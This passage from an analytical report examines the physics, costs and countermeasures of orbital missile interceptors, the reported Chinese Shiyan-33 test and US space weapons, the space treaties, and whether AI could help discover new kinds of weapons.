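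### Faster interceptors weigh more

Faster interceptors could reduce the number of satellites needed. Erwin reports that the US Space Force has asked companies for interceptors that can change their velocity by 10 kilometres per second. Most earlier studies assumed 4 or 6.

But the extra fuel makes a faster interceptor much heavier. Stein and colleagues used David Wright's equations to calculate the weight of a complete satellite for three interceptor speeds. Multiplying each weight by the number of satellites needed for the Chinese silo field gives the total weight in orbit.

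| Interceptor speed | Weight of one satellite | Satellites needed | Total weight in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kilometres per second | 0.7 tonnes | 27,319 | 19,500 tonnes |
| 6 kilometres per second | 1.8 tonnes | 12,452 | 22,800 tonnes |
| 8 kilometres per second | 5.4 tonnes | 7,094 | 38,400 tonnes |

A system using the slowest interceptor needs the most satellites but weighs the least in total. The American Physical Society's 2003 study likewise found that an interceptor speed of 4 kilometres per second minimized the system's total weight.

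Very fast interceptors also spend most of the available time accelerating. At ten times the force of gravity, an interceptor needs 102 of the 120 seconds available against a solid-fuelled missile to reach 10 kilometres per second. It would cover about 690 kilometres, compared with 400 for the slower one, and would reduce the number of satellites by a factor of three. By Wright's equations, though, each would weigh nearly 20 tonnes, and the constellation would weigh about nine times as much as one with the slower interceptors.

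*Space-Based Missile Defense*, a 2026 paper by Wright in the journal Science & Global Security, applies this reasoning to a commercial proposal. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had suggested "Brilliant Swarms", up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each, for about $25 billion. Wright found that the kill vehicle and the fuel it needs to steer into a missile would weigh about 95 kilograms, not counting the booster and the rest of the satellite.

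He compared two ways of arranging the 2,000 satellites, according to defensehub's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*. Booz Allen wanted to fly them in groups of five. Each group would have to cover 950 kilometres, and with 30 seconds to decide, none could reach a missile during its boost phase. To catch it slightly later, during its ascent, each satellite would have to weigh 10.9 tonnes. If the satellites were spread evenly, they could intercept a missile during its boost phase, but each would have to weigh about 2.5 tonnes. Satellites of 240 kilograms, three times the proposed maximum, would leave more than 75% of the sky at middle latitudes undefended.

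Wright argues that partial coverage "in practice" amounts to no coverage, because an attacker can predict the gaps and launch through them. This is right for an attacker who can choose when to launch, but less convincing for a government that fears losing its missiles to an air strike within minutes and has to fire whether or not a gap is overhead.

### Brilliant Pebbles

The United States had much of this argument in the 1980s and 1990s over Brilliant Pebbles, part of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Each Pebble would orbit inside a protective satellite, called a life jacket, and shed it before attacking. Supporters expected each interceptor to weigh only about 45 kilograms, and the first phase was to include 4,600.

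In 1990 Gregory Canavan and the physicist Edward Teller published a method for calculating how many interceptors the country would need. Stein and colleagues use the same method today. Canavan and Teller sized their constellation against the SS-18, a large Soviet missile with ten warheads, and assumed it would release the last one 600 seconds after launch. They concluded that the system would be worth its cost, and proposed a $1 billion trial with 100 Pebbles.

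Allowing 600 seconds made the problem look much easier than it was. Stein and colleagues used data on a Russian space rocket with the same first two stages to calculate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. The rest of Canavan and Teller's 600 seconds covers the release of the warheads. After 595 seconds, nine of the ten would already have been released. Because the number of satellites needed is inversely proportional to the square of the time available, allowing 250 seconds instead of 600 increases it nearly sixfold.

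In 1991, auditors at what is now the Government Accountability Office estimated that the first phase would cost $6.4 billion, or about $1.4 million for each Pebble ($3.4 million in today's money). The government cancelled the programme in 1993, before anyone could find out whether this was realistic. The following year, some of the technology flew to the Moon on a scientific probe, Clementine, which cost about $91 million in today's money, excluding its launch. With fuel, it weighed 424 kilograms, nearly ten times as much as the proposed interceptor. Clementine was a single spacecraft built for a different journey, so its cost is a poor guide to the price of a mass-produced Pebble.

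### How an attacker could respond

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, replied to Canavan and Teller that an attacker could build missiles that burned faster. He estimated that a solid-fuelled missile with a burn time of 100 seconds would be only 5% heavier than an ordinary one. An earlier government panel reportedly heard that 60 seconds was possible if the missile's payload was cut by slightly less than 20%.

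Either change would greatly increase the number of satellites needed. If interceptors still fired 45 seconds after launch, a 100-second missile would leave them 55 seconds to fly and a reach of 220 kilometres. The formula then gives about 3,900 satellites in orbit for each one within reach of the missile. A 60-second missile would leave 15 seconds, in which an interceptor starting from rest at ten times the force of gravity would cover only about 11 kilometres, too short a reach for any practical number of satellites to be enough.

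Stein and colleagues found that stopping four missiles that burn for only 100 seconds would take 5,646 interceptors with a speed of 4 kilometres per second, assuming a 30-second reaction time. They used this case to show how much burn time matters, and North Korea has not shown that it can build such a missile. Russia and China are better placed to do so, and Russia reportedly designed its Topol-M missile to burn faster than its predecessor to make it harder to intercept. Replacing an arsenal is slow and expensive, but so is building the constellation of interceptors, which the American Physical Society expects to take a decade or more.

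Decoys are less of a problem in the boost phase than later. Once a missile's engines have stopped, light balloons travel through space just as a warhead does, but a decoy in the boost phase has to be a rocket with a similar exhaust. An attacker could still launch cheap rockets without warheads alongside the real missiles, and a defence that fires within seconds would have little chance to tell them apart. Adding ten such rockets to ten missiles would double the number of interceptors needed. Stein and colleagues also suggest that China could use up the interceptors in peacetime by regularly launching research rockets with boosters that resemble those of a real missile.

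A faster, more automatic defence needs fewer satellites, but it is more likely to fire at a decoy or a peaceful space launch. If a person has 30 seconds to check before it fires, stopping a solid-fuelled missile takes more than twice as many satellites.

Most large missiles with several warheads carry them on a single small spacecraft, the bus, which releases them one at a time after the main engines stop. An interceptor has to hit the bus early to destroy most of the warheads. Russia has tested giving each warhead its own small rocket, so that one hit after the engines stop would destroy only one warhead. Without that change, Stein and colleagues find that 2,646 interceptors could engage 34 of Russia's new Sarmat missiles. That is a small number for so large an attack, but the calculation allows the interceptors to arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when the bus has already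 released most of the warheads. They write that doubling this constellation, to allow two shots at each missile, would cost about $4 billion, but their table implies about $23 billion.

The attacker could also disable satellites before launching. Only about 20 of the 7,800 in the budget office's constellation would be in reach of its launch sites at any moment. It would have to disable those 20 and then launch quickly, because others would replace them within about 200 seconds. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles for a fortieth of what the Pebbles cost. The satellite-killing missiles that Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than the weapons in that study. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable many satellites at once, and an attacker might also strike before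 the constellation was complete.

### The case for building them

Supporters first argue that launch and manufacturing have improved since the earlier studies. The American Physical Society called orbital interceptors impractical in its 2003 study partly because the United States could not build a thousand or more of them or launch five to ten times as much as it then did. The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary* argues that this conclusion should be reconsidered now that SpaceX has transformed the launch business. Aerospace America cites the thousands of Starlink and OneWeb communications satellites in orbit as proof that companies can mass-produce small spacecraft. Starlink alone now has about 10,500 satellites, more than the budget office's whole constellation.

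This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could launch so many satellites. The American Physical Society accepts that commercial companies have cut launch costs by a factor of 20, and that this could make interceptors at least ten times cheaper than older estimates, but adds that no Pentagon programme has yet achieved such savings across a whole system. Commercial satellite networks can also tolerate more failures. If a Starlink satellite breaks down, a customer's connection suffers briefly, whereas a failed interceptor could let a nuclear warhead through.

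Low launch prices have misled supporters too. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, suggested that an interceptor layer would cost about $20 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No, Space-Based Missile Defense Will Not Cost Only $20 Billion* pointed out that this would pay only for putting the interceptors into orbit.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, objects that outside estimates are scaled up from old systems. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes that the budget office had to assume a lot, including the number and type of interceptors. He credits the office for admitting that it does not know the eventual price, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

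Guetlein's objection applies much more to the price of each satellite than to the number needed. The number depends on the interceptor's speed and the time available, which are the same for new and old designs. But the price could be much lower. Booz Allen's proposal implies about $12 million for each satellite before launch, and 30,000 at that price would cost $360 billion. At the $1.3 million that Stein and colleagues assume, they would cost $39 billion. So a cheap, mass-produced interceptor might make a defence against ten missiles affordable. It would help much less against Russia or China, which could launch hundreds.

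Better tactics might reduce the number somewhat. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (2026), William Priedhorsky and James Wells, both members of the American Physical Society's study group, propose firing as soon as a missile appears and correcting the interceptor's course on the way. They found in simulations that this could substantially reduce the number of interceptors, but it requires motors whose thrust can vary widely. Firing at 30 seconds instead of 45 would give an interceptor 135 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18, and the simple formula then calls for 21% fewer satellites. Detecting the launch reliably is still difficult, a problem they leave for later work.

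The supporters' strongest argument is that the system does not have to stop every missile. Defense One's *A Missile-Defense Layer in Space Is Affordable and Makes Sense* (2018) presented orbital interceptors as one layer that would stop some missiles before ground-based interceptors dealt with the rest. If each layer stops 80% of the missiles that reach it, one layer would let through an average of two missiles out of ten, and two independent layers would let through 0.4. But the layers might not be independent. The American Physical Society warns that debris from a broken missile could confuse the next layer's sensors, and that a hit could leave a surviving warhead tumbling unexpectedly.

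A small attack is also the only one for which the numbers look manageable. Four hundred interceptors could cover a single Hwasong-15 if fired immediately, and 1,600 could cover four launched together. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a similarly limited purpose for the programme, which is to defend against attempts to kill the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states. But North Korea already has the faster-burning Hwasong-18, which would require four times as many interceptors. The American Physical Society also thinks interceptors on drones off the Korean coast might be able to stop the slower-burning Hwasong-15, though nobody has worked out how many drones that would take.

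Supporters can expect some evidence soon. The administration wants to demonstrate an orbital interceptor by 2028, and China reportedly fired one at a missile in October 2026, though it is unclear whether the test worked (Trevithick, 2026, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*). A hit would show that a kill vehicle can distinguish a missile from its exhaust, which is a real engineering question, but it would not change the number of satellites needed.

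Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who led the American Physical Society's study, remain unpersuaded and made their case in October in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). Guetlein has become more cautious. Orbital interceptors are no longer an essential part of Golden Dome, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. If intercepting missiles from space during their boost phase "is not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it", he said, because the programme has other options.

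## Which weapons are in orbit now, and what does the law allow?

The United States says it has weapons in orbit, and American officials say China tested one there in the autumn of 2026. American and German officials suspect that Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for orbit. Only the Russian weapon would clearly be illegal, because the main treaty on space bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. The treaty does not ban interceptors, lasers or tungsten rods there.

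### The American disclosure

On September 14, 2026, Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, told a conference near Washington that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", meaning weapons that disable or protect satellites. He said they could defend American forces against "hostile adversary action". Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, calls this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement so far that it operates offensive weapons in space. When the host asked for details, Meink said the phrase was "very well thought out" and would not elaborate.

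The phrase could cover many devices. *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) lists several ways for one satellite to attack another: firing a projectile, grabbing the target with a robotic arm, spraying its cameras or solar panels, jamming its radio signals, or ramming it. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a research group that tracks these weapons, guessed that Meink meant jammers. They leave no debris, and she says Russia and China already have them in orbit (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). Her guess fits Meink's words, since jamming an enemy's satellites would help protect the troops and ships those satellites were tracking, though a projectile could do the same.

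Samson also explained that the statement was new because Meink was the first official to acknowledge an orbiting device designed as a weapon. Many other satellites could do harm if their operators wanted them to. For example, Northrop Grumman showed in 2020 that one spacecraft could move another, as a commercial service, and China did the same in 2022.

On December 5, Meink said he had made the announcement as a message to adversaries, according to *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander* (Altman, 2026). He argued that the United States and its allies had long held back from developing space weapons in the hope that others would too, but that it had become irresponsible to keep holding back while China tested its own. He said the United States had also tested weapons in space, but would not say what kind. President Trump had said much the same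 four days earlier. Outsiders therefore know that the American weapons exist, but not how many there are, what they do or how well they work.

### The Shiyan-33 test

On December 1, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that China had tested a weapon in low orbit in October. A Pentagon official then told Trevithick and Altman that the department was "aware" of a recent test. On December 4, Reuters gave the details in a story that The Straits Times published as *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Three people familiar with the test said that a satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile towards a missile launched from Earth. The next day Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, became the first US official to discuss the test by name and in public.

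These sources do not all support the same claims:

| Claim | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| China recently tested a weapon in space | The Pentagon and Paparo |
| The weapon was for air and missile defence | Paparo and three anonymous sources |
| Shiyan-33 fired it | Three anonymous sources |
| The target was a missile launched from Earth | Three anonymous sources; Paparo described a launch meant to hide the test |
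| The missile left Taiyuan, in northern China, on October 31 | The satellite's path matches a reported launch there; nobody has confirmed the link |
| The projectile hit | Nobody has said so |

The accounts differ most on the missile's role. Reuters' sources described it as the target, while Paparo said China had tried to "mask" the test with a launch from the ground. Altman concludes that its role is now unclear. Both accounts could be true, because a target missile would also give China an innocent explanation for activity in the area. If the missile was just a distraction, the test showed only that a satellite can release a projectile, which is much easier than hitting something with it.

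Radar data from the private tracking company LeoLabs show that Shiyan-33 made several small altitude changes around the time of the test. Another company, Vantor, photographed the satellite from about 50 kilometres away in August and again in November. Trevithick reports that the pictures show steerable thrusters and, in November, what Vantor thinks is a ring for attaching the satellite to its rocket. They do not clearly show a launcher, although an interceptor used in a vacuum need not look like an ordinary missile. The pictures are consistent with the story but do not prove it, because many peaceful satellites can manoeuvre too.

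The size of Shiyan-33's solar panels makes it less likely that the satellite carries a powerful laser that fires often. Its two panels measure about 2.5 by 3.5 metres each. At an assumed efficiency of 30%, they would supply roughly 7 kilowatts in full sunlight, and a 100-kilowatt laser needs about 40 times that while firing. The satellite could still store enough energy for an occasional shot.

Two of the sources said the test left no debris that would endanger other spacecraft, and ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) described it as "likely not explosive". Neither point shows that the projectile missed. A missile travelling between two places on Earth is not in orbit, so most of the wreckage from a collision would soon fall back.

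Even a hit would have been easier than stopping an enemy's missile, because China knew when Shiyan-33 would pass overhead and could have timed the launch to suit. If its interceptor had a reach of 480 kilometres, as in the American Physical Society's model, the satellite would have been close enough for about two minutes on a direct pass. A defender cannot time an enemy's launch to fall within that window. Samson told Reuters that China would "run into the same problems" as Golden Dome in building a working system.

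The test may matter sooner as a threat to satellites. A satellite follows a predictable path and stays in orbit for years, so an attacker can wait for a good opportunity and needs far fewer weapons. Two of Reuters' sources said American officials also saw this danger.

### The American interceptor programme

In April 2026 the US Space Force announced 20 agreements with 12 companies to develop orbital interceptors for Golden Dome, according to Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*. The agreements are worth up to $3.2 billion in total, though some later reports treat that maximum as money already committed. Even the maximum would be less than half of one per cent of what the Congressional Budget Office expects a full constellation to cost over 20 years.

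On August 11 General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, said the companies had finished their first important tests. These were all on the ground and included sending sensor data to interceptor systems and trying out spacecraft propulsion. Meink said in September that the programme had gone from "initial contract to flight-ready hardware in less than one year". That is fast by Pentagon standards, but flight-ready hardware may not be able to hit a missile until much later.

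Northrop Grumman plans a demonstration in orbit in 2027 with Apex Space, a satellite maker, and Lockheed Martin plans one by 2028. The Space Force wants to show an early version working with the rest of Golden Dome by 2028. On the public record, China has already fired an interceptor from orbit. No American test of an interceptor in orbit was publicly known as of December 4, according to Trevithick. Meink said the next day that the United States was still ahead of China but gave no details, according to Dunya News' *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare* (2026).

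The Space Force wants the interceptors to hit missiles in the boost phase, warheads in midcourse as they coast through space, and hypersonic weapons as they glide through the upper atmosphere. A long-range warhead coasts for around 20 minutes, so an interceptor can come from much further away and the constellation can be smaller, but the defence has to deal with decoys.

Whether boost-phase interceptors are deployed may depend more on money than on test results. Guetlein has said he will not produce them if they are unaffordable, and Meink called funding for Golden Dome his biggest worry. Trevithick thinks a budget dispute and the Republican Party's heavy losses in the November elections have made the programme's future less certain. A successful test in 2027 or 2028 might therefore lead to nothing larger, as happened with the Airborne Laser.

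### Soviet and Russian weapons

The Soviet Union put weapons in orbit more than half a century ago, although Paparo called the Chinese test the first use of a weapon from space "ever". That test may have been the first shot at a missile from space. Between 1968 and 1982 the Soviet Union tested satellites that flew close to a target and blew up, showering it with fragments. In the 1970s it armed a spacecraft with Shchit-1, a 23-millimetre aircraft cannon, which Trevithick and Altman describe as the only gun known to have been fired in space. Soviet engineers also developed Shchit-2, designed to launch a small missile, but it apparently never reached orbit.

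The most ambitious Soviet attempt was Polyus, an 80-tonne test version of a planned laser battle station, which the first Energia rocket launched in May 1987. The rocket was big enough to lift such a station, but the Soviet Union did not yet have a laser worth putting on it, and Polyus flew without its main laser. After separating from the rocket, the spacecraft turned too far, fired its engines in the wrong direction and fell into the Pacific.

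Russia has continued some of this work. In 2020 the United States accused it of firing a projectile from an "inspector" satellite. Operators say such satellites approach others to check them for damage, but inspectors could also spy on or attack other satellites. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, and the debris endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members.

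The most serious allegation is that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. American officials made it in 2024, and indicated that an unarmed test satellite was already in orbit. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, several German news organisations said NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded. The German government said it took them very seriously, but would not confirm them.

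A nuclear explosion in orbit damages satellites far from the blast. It releases huge numbers of fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps in belts around the planet. Satellites pass through these belts on every orbit, and the radiation gradually ruins their electronics. An American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962 disabled several satellites this way over the following months, including Telstar, an early communications satellite. Because the radiation would damage every country's satellites, including the attacker's, the weapon would suit a state that depended on space much less than its enemy did.

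Officials in at least two countries have voiced this suspicion over more than two years, but none has published evidence of a bomb. Major General Michael Traut, the head of Germany's Space Command, spoke in June only of a "suspicion" that Russia "may be working on technology" for such a weapon. Trackers would detect the launch of a new satellite within hours, but they could not tell from its orbit what was inside.

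### What the Outer Space Treaty bans

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in 1967, and China joined in 1983. Article IV forbids states from placing nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit, or stationing them elsewhere in space. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not ban bases, tests or conventional weapons in the space around the Earth.

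The ban applies to nuclear weapons in orbit, so a long-range missile that passes through space without entering orbit is legal even with a nuclear warhead. The Soviet Union tested this limit from the late 1960s by deploying a missile that could send a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a lap. The United States chose not to call this a violation, partly because the warhead would not complete an orbit and partly because the Soviet tests had carried no nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in 1983.

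An older agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in space. Russia and the United States are parties to both treaties, but China never joined the 1963 treaty. Together, the treaties would rule out both an orbital bomb and an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Edward Teller promoted in the 1980s.

| Weapon in orbit | Does a treaty ban it there? |
|---|---|
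| Nuclear bomb | Yes |
| Laser powered by a nuclear explosion | Yes |
| Interceptor that works by collision | No, although the United States and the Soviet Union banned it between themselves in 1972 |
| Tungsten rod | No |
| High-energy laser | No, unless someone designed it to blind people |
| Microwave weapon or jammer | No |

A weapon that hasn't been invented yet is harder to classify. The Outer Space Treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, so governments usually rely on a definition that a United Nations commission adopted in 1948. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. If AI helped to discover a new way of destroying a city, Article IV would probably keep it out of orbit, but a weapon that destroyed one ship or satellite at a time would be legal there, however novel it was. Rods dropped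 from orbit are far too weak to count as weapons of mass destruction.

The treaty also requires states to respect one another's interests in space, and to consult first if they expect an activity to interfere harmfully with other countries' satellites. The duty to consult might apply to a weapons test that could scatter debris, but it is a weak restraint in practice because the state planning the test decides for itself whether harmful interference is likely.

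### The missile defence treaty of 1972

For 30 years, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 held the two largest nuclear powers to a stricter rule. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to develop, test or deploy missile defences based in space, in the air or at sea. They reasoned that if neither side could block the other's missiles, neither would need to keep building more. The United States could not have put Brilliant Pebbles into service without changing the treaty or leaving it.

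The negotiators also tried to cover weapons that did not yet exist. In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, both sides promised to discuss limits on any future defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. Because the statement left the limits themselves to later talks, the Reagan administration was able to argue in 1985 that the United States could develop and test such weapons in space, and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy them. Several of the treaty's negotiators and leading senators rejected that reading, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter one in 1993.

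President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty ended in June 2002, along with its ban on orbital interceptors. China was never a party, so the Shiyan-33 test would not have broken the treaty even if it had still been in force.

### Legal reviews and the ban on blinding lasers

Other rules apply to weapons wherever they are. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to check whether international law would forbid any new weapon it studies, develops or acquires. Lawyers ask, for example, whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether troops can aim it at a particular military target. A rod that could not be steered accurately to its target might fail the second test, while a jammer would usually pass both.

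The duty starts when a state studies a weapon, so it would cover an AI-generated design before anyone built it. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon rules require similar reviews. No international body checks these reviews, and governments seldom publish the results. An Article 36 review may keep a state from adopting an illegal weapon by mistake, but it can do little to prevent deliberate violations.

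Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies used it widely. A 1995 protocol bars states from using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or transferring them to anyone else. A Chinese company was already marketing such a laser that year. The United States, Russia and China all joined later. The ban exempts accidental blinding by lasers meant for other purposes, including those aimed at cameras and sensors, so lasers that shoot down drones or dazzle satellites are lawful.

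The ban on blinding lasers was probably easier to agree on than a ban on orbital weapons would be. Blinding lasers were horrifying, and no major power's defence plans depended on them. Governments would find it much harder to give up an interceptor that might stop a nuclear missile or blind the satellites that guide an enemy's ships.

### Why there is no wider ban

Russia and China have long proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in space. They submitted a draft to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 2008 and a revised version in 2014. The treaty would cover weapons based on any physical principle, so it would deal with new inventions much better than Article IV does. It would also ban Golden Dome's interceptors and, if the reports are right, whatever Shiyan-33 fired.

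Successive American governments have objected that the draft includes no way to verify compliance and would not stop states from building ground-based missiles to destroy satellites. Both objections are sound. Russia and China had such missiles, so the draft would have restricted the planned American interceptors more than their own best-tested weapons.

The United States has preferred limits on behaviour. In April 2022 it promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites. That December, 155 states voted for a United Nations resolution calling on others to make the same promise, and nine voted against it, including Russia and China. The promise also suited American interests, because it would reduce the debris that threatens American satellites, the most of any country, and would leave the United States free to put interceptors in orbit.

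The same disagreement prevented action on nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm that nobody may put them in orbit. Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained. Russia said the text should have covered all weapons, but its own broader proposal failed the following month. Russia had already promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, so wanting a wider ban was a poor reason to veto a resolution that repeated the promise. The veto also made the American accusation look more credible.

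Neither China nor Russia changed its position after Meink's disclosure. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space and repeated that it opposed an arms race there, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry said the Americans were ignoring the possible consequences of a conflict, as The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026) reports. Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, said Russia would keep pressing for a ban on all weapons in space, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026).

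Samson had expected this kind of response. She told Smith that China and Russia would use Meink's statement to portray the United States as the "bad actor" or to justify weapons of their own. She also said the United States had the most to lose from a war in space. Meink in effect replies that China would have gone ahead anyway. China had launched Shiyan-33 almost six months before he spoke, which partly supports him. But the timing doesn't show whether American plans for orbital interceptors, public since January 2025, had encouraged China to build it.

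China has not confirmed the test. On December 8 a defence ministry spokesman dismissed "baseless hype" about a Chinese threat in space and called on other countries to stop turning space into a battlefield, according to China Military Online's *China opposes baseless hype of so-called China space threat* (2026).

Verification would be difficult even if all three governments wanted a ban. The Outer Space Treaty lets states visit one another's bases on the Moon but gives them no right to inspect satellites in orbit. Vantor photographed Shiyan-33 from within about 50 kilometres, but the images showed no clear sign of a launcher. Inspectors would probably have to examine satellites before launch, which would also expose the secrets of ordinary spy satellites. The Russian and Chinese drafts left verification to a later agreement.

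## Could there be weapons that nobody has thought of?

AI might discover a weapon that people have overlooked. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they list destructive "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated" among the dangers. This version of the claim is the hardest to refute because the weaknesses of lasers and orbital rods don't count against it.

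An unknown weapon could come from only three sources. It might use new physics, meaning an undiscovered force or particle. It might use an effect that follows from known laws but that nobody has noticed or exploited. Or it might combine existing parts in a new way. MacAskill and Moorhouse list nine military technologies from the past century, including jet aircraft, radar, stealth and drones. Only one of the nine, the atomic bomb, depended on a physical effect that nobody knew in 1925.

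### New physics

Physicists know that their theories are incomplete and cannot explain dark matter, for example. But in a 1996 talk, *The Triumph and Limitations of Quantum Field Theory*, the physicist David Gross pointed out that quantum field theory, the modern account of particles and forces, works over more than 60 powers of ten in distance, up to the size of the universe.

Weinberg (2021), in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, treats today's theories as approximations that hold at energies far below a million billion gigaelectronvolts. The most powerful accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, reaches about 14,000 gigaelectronvolts, so the deeper physics he had in mind might appear only at energies some 70 billion times higher.

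Physicists could also find surprises at lower energies, but a weapon has to act on ordinary matter. A new force strong enough to break steel or stop a computer chip would also disturb the atoms in everyday experiments, so physicists would probably have noticed it already. A force too weak for them to notice would be hard to use to cause damage.

Better reasoning would not remove the need for experiments either. According to *Relativistic quantum mechanics and quantum field theory* (2025), the theory that Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam proposed in 1967–68 led physicists to look for two heavy particles, the W and the Z, but physicists did not find them until the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect AI to speed up particle physics less than mathematics, because the experiments are slow and expensive.

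AI has made progress within existing theories. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro helped find a general formula for how gluons interact, which researchers then verified. Gluons are the particles that bind quarks together, and physicists have had a theory of them since the 1970s. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) discusses what skills AI would need for a paradigm-shifting discovery in physics, which it has yet to make. New physics is therefore the least likely source of a new weapon.

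### Known physics that nobody has used

Fission shows that known physical laws can have major consequences nobody has noticed. It involved no new force, and Meitner and Frisch explained it within days using an existing model of the nucleus. Stealth aircraft are a less dramatic example. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a way to calculate how radio waves scatter from the edges of an object. Engineers at the American company Lockheed read a translation in the 1970s and used it to design an aircraft that radar could hardly detect. The Soviet Union had let him publish because it saw no military value in the work.

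An AI system that had read everything might find more cases like Ufimtsev's, and AI systems can now run experiments too. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) describes Qiushi Discovery Engine, an AI system that ran an open-ended study on real laboratory equipment. It proposed an effect in which the output light depends on the products of pairs of inputs, then confirmed it by experiment. The models behind chatbots rely on a similar operation, so the effect might lead to faster and more efficient computers. This was the first time an AI system had found and experimentally confirmed a previously unreported physical mechanism on its own.

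This is good evidence that AI can find unused effects, at least in fields like optics, where experiments are quick and failures cost little. Experiments on nuclear reactions or very strong materials take far longer. The effect Qiushi found also has no obvious use as a weapon.

### New combinations of existing parts

Radar came out of a question about a death ray. In early 1935, Britain's Air Ministry asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that they could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough of the waves for a receiver to detect it. In February, they detected a bomber from its reflections of a BBC transmitter's signal. Britain had about 20 radar stations along its coast when war began in September 1939.

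Guided bombs also combined familiar parts. Engineers added a light sensor and movable fins to an ordinary bomb so it would steer towards a spot of laser light. The first laser worked in 1960, and American aircraft were dropping laser-guided bombs in Vietnam by 1968. Hundreds of American sorties had failed to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge before May 1972, when a raid by 14 aircraft, most of them carrying guided bombs, succeeded.

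Radar and laser guidance changed warfare without being new classes of weapon, since radar does no damage and a guided bomb still explodes. AI could plausibly find something comparable. If engineers had 1,000 useful devices and effects, they could combine three of them in about 166 million ways. People have considered only a tiny fraction of such combinations, and an AI system could look at all of them.

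But it would also have to recognise the good ones. Suppose that 100 of those combinations would make an important weapon, and that the AI system misjudges only one combination in 1,000. It would identify nearly all of the 100, but it would also wrongly select about 166,000 that do not work. Somebody would then have to separate the two groups by better calculation or by experiment.

### How much energy a kilogram can hold

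Physics sets a firm limit on how much destructive energy a weapon can carry. The table gives the energy per kilogram of material, not counting casings and machinery. Real weapons release only part of that energy.

| Source of energy | Megajoules per kilogram | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|
| TNT, a chemical explosive | 4.2 | 1 |
| Motion in low orbit | 30 | 7 times |
| Hafnium isomer, if it could release everything at once | 1.3 million | 300,000 times |
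| Fission of uranium-235 | 80 million | 19 million times |
| Antimatter meeting an equal mass of matter | 90 billion | 21 billion times |

Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. A chemical explosion only rearranges the outer electrons of atoms, and a molecule of TNT releases about 10 electronvolts. A uranium nucleus weighs about the same as that molecule but releases about 200 million electronvolts when it splits. AI may find explosives somewhat better than today's, but it cannot find a chemical explosive a thousand times as strong as TNT. No material could release more energy per kilogram than antimatter, because all of its mass is converted into energy.

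The limit does not apply to precision or numbers. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb that lands ten times closer to its target needs only a thousandth as much explosive to do the same damage. A thousand small drones can attack a thousand weak points. A weapon can also draw its energy from an outside source, as a laser does from a generator, or release energy already in the target, for example by setting fire to a fuel depot.

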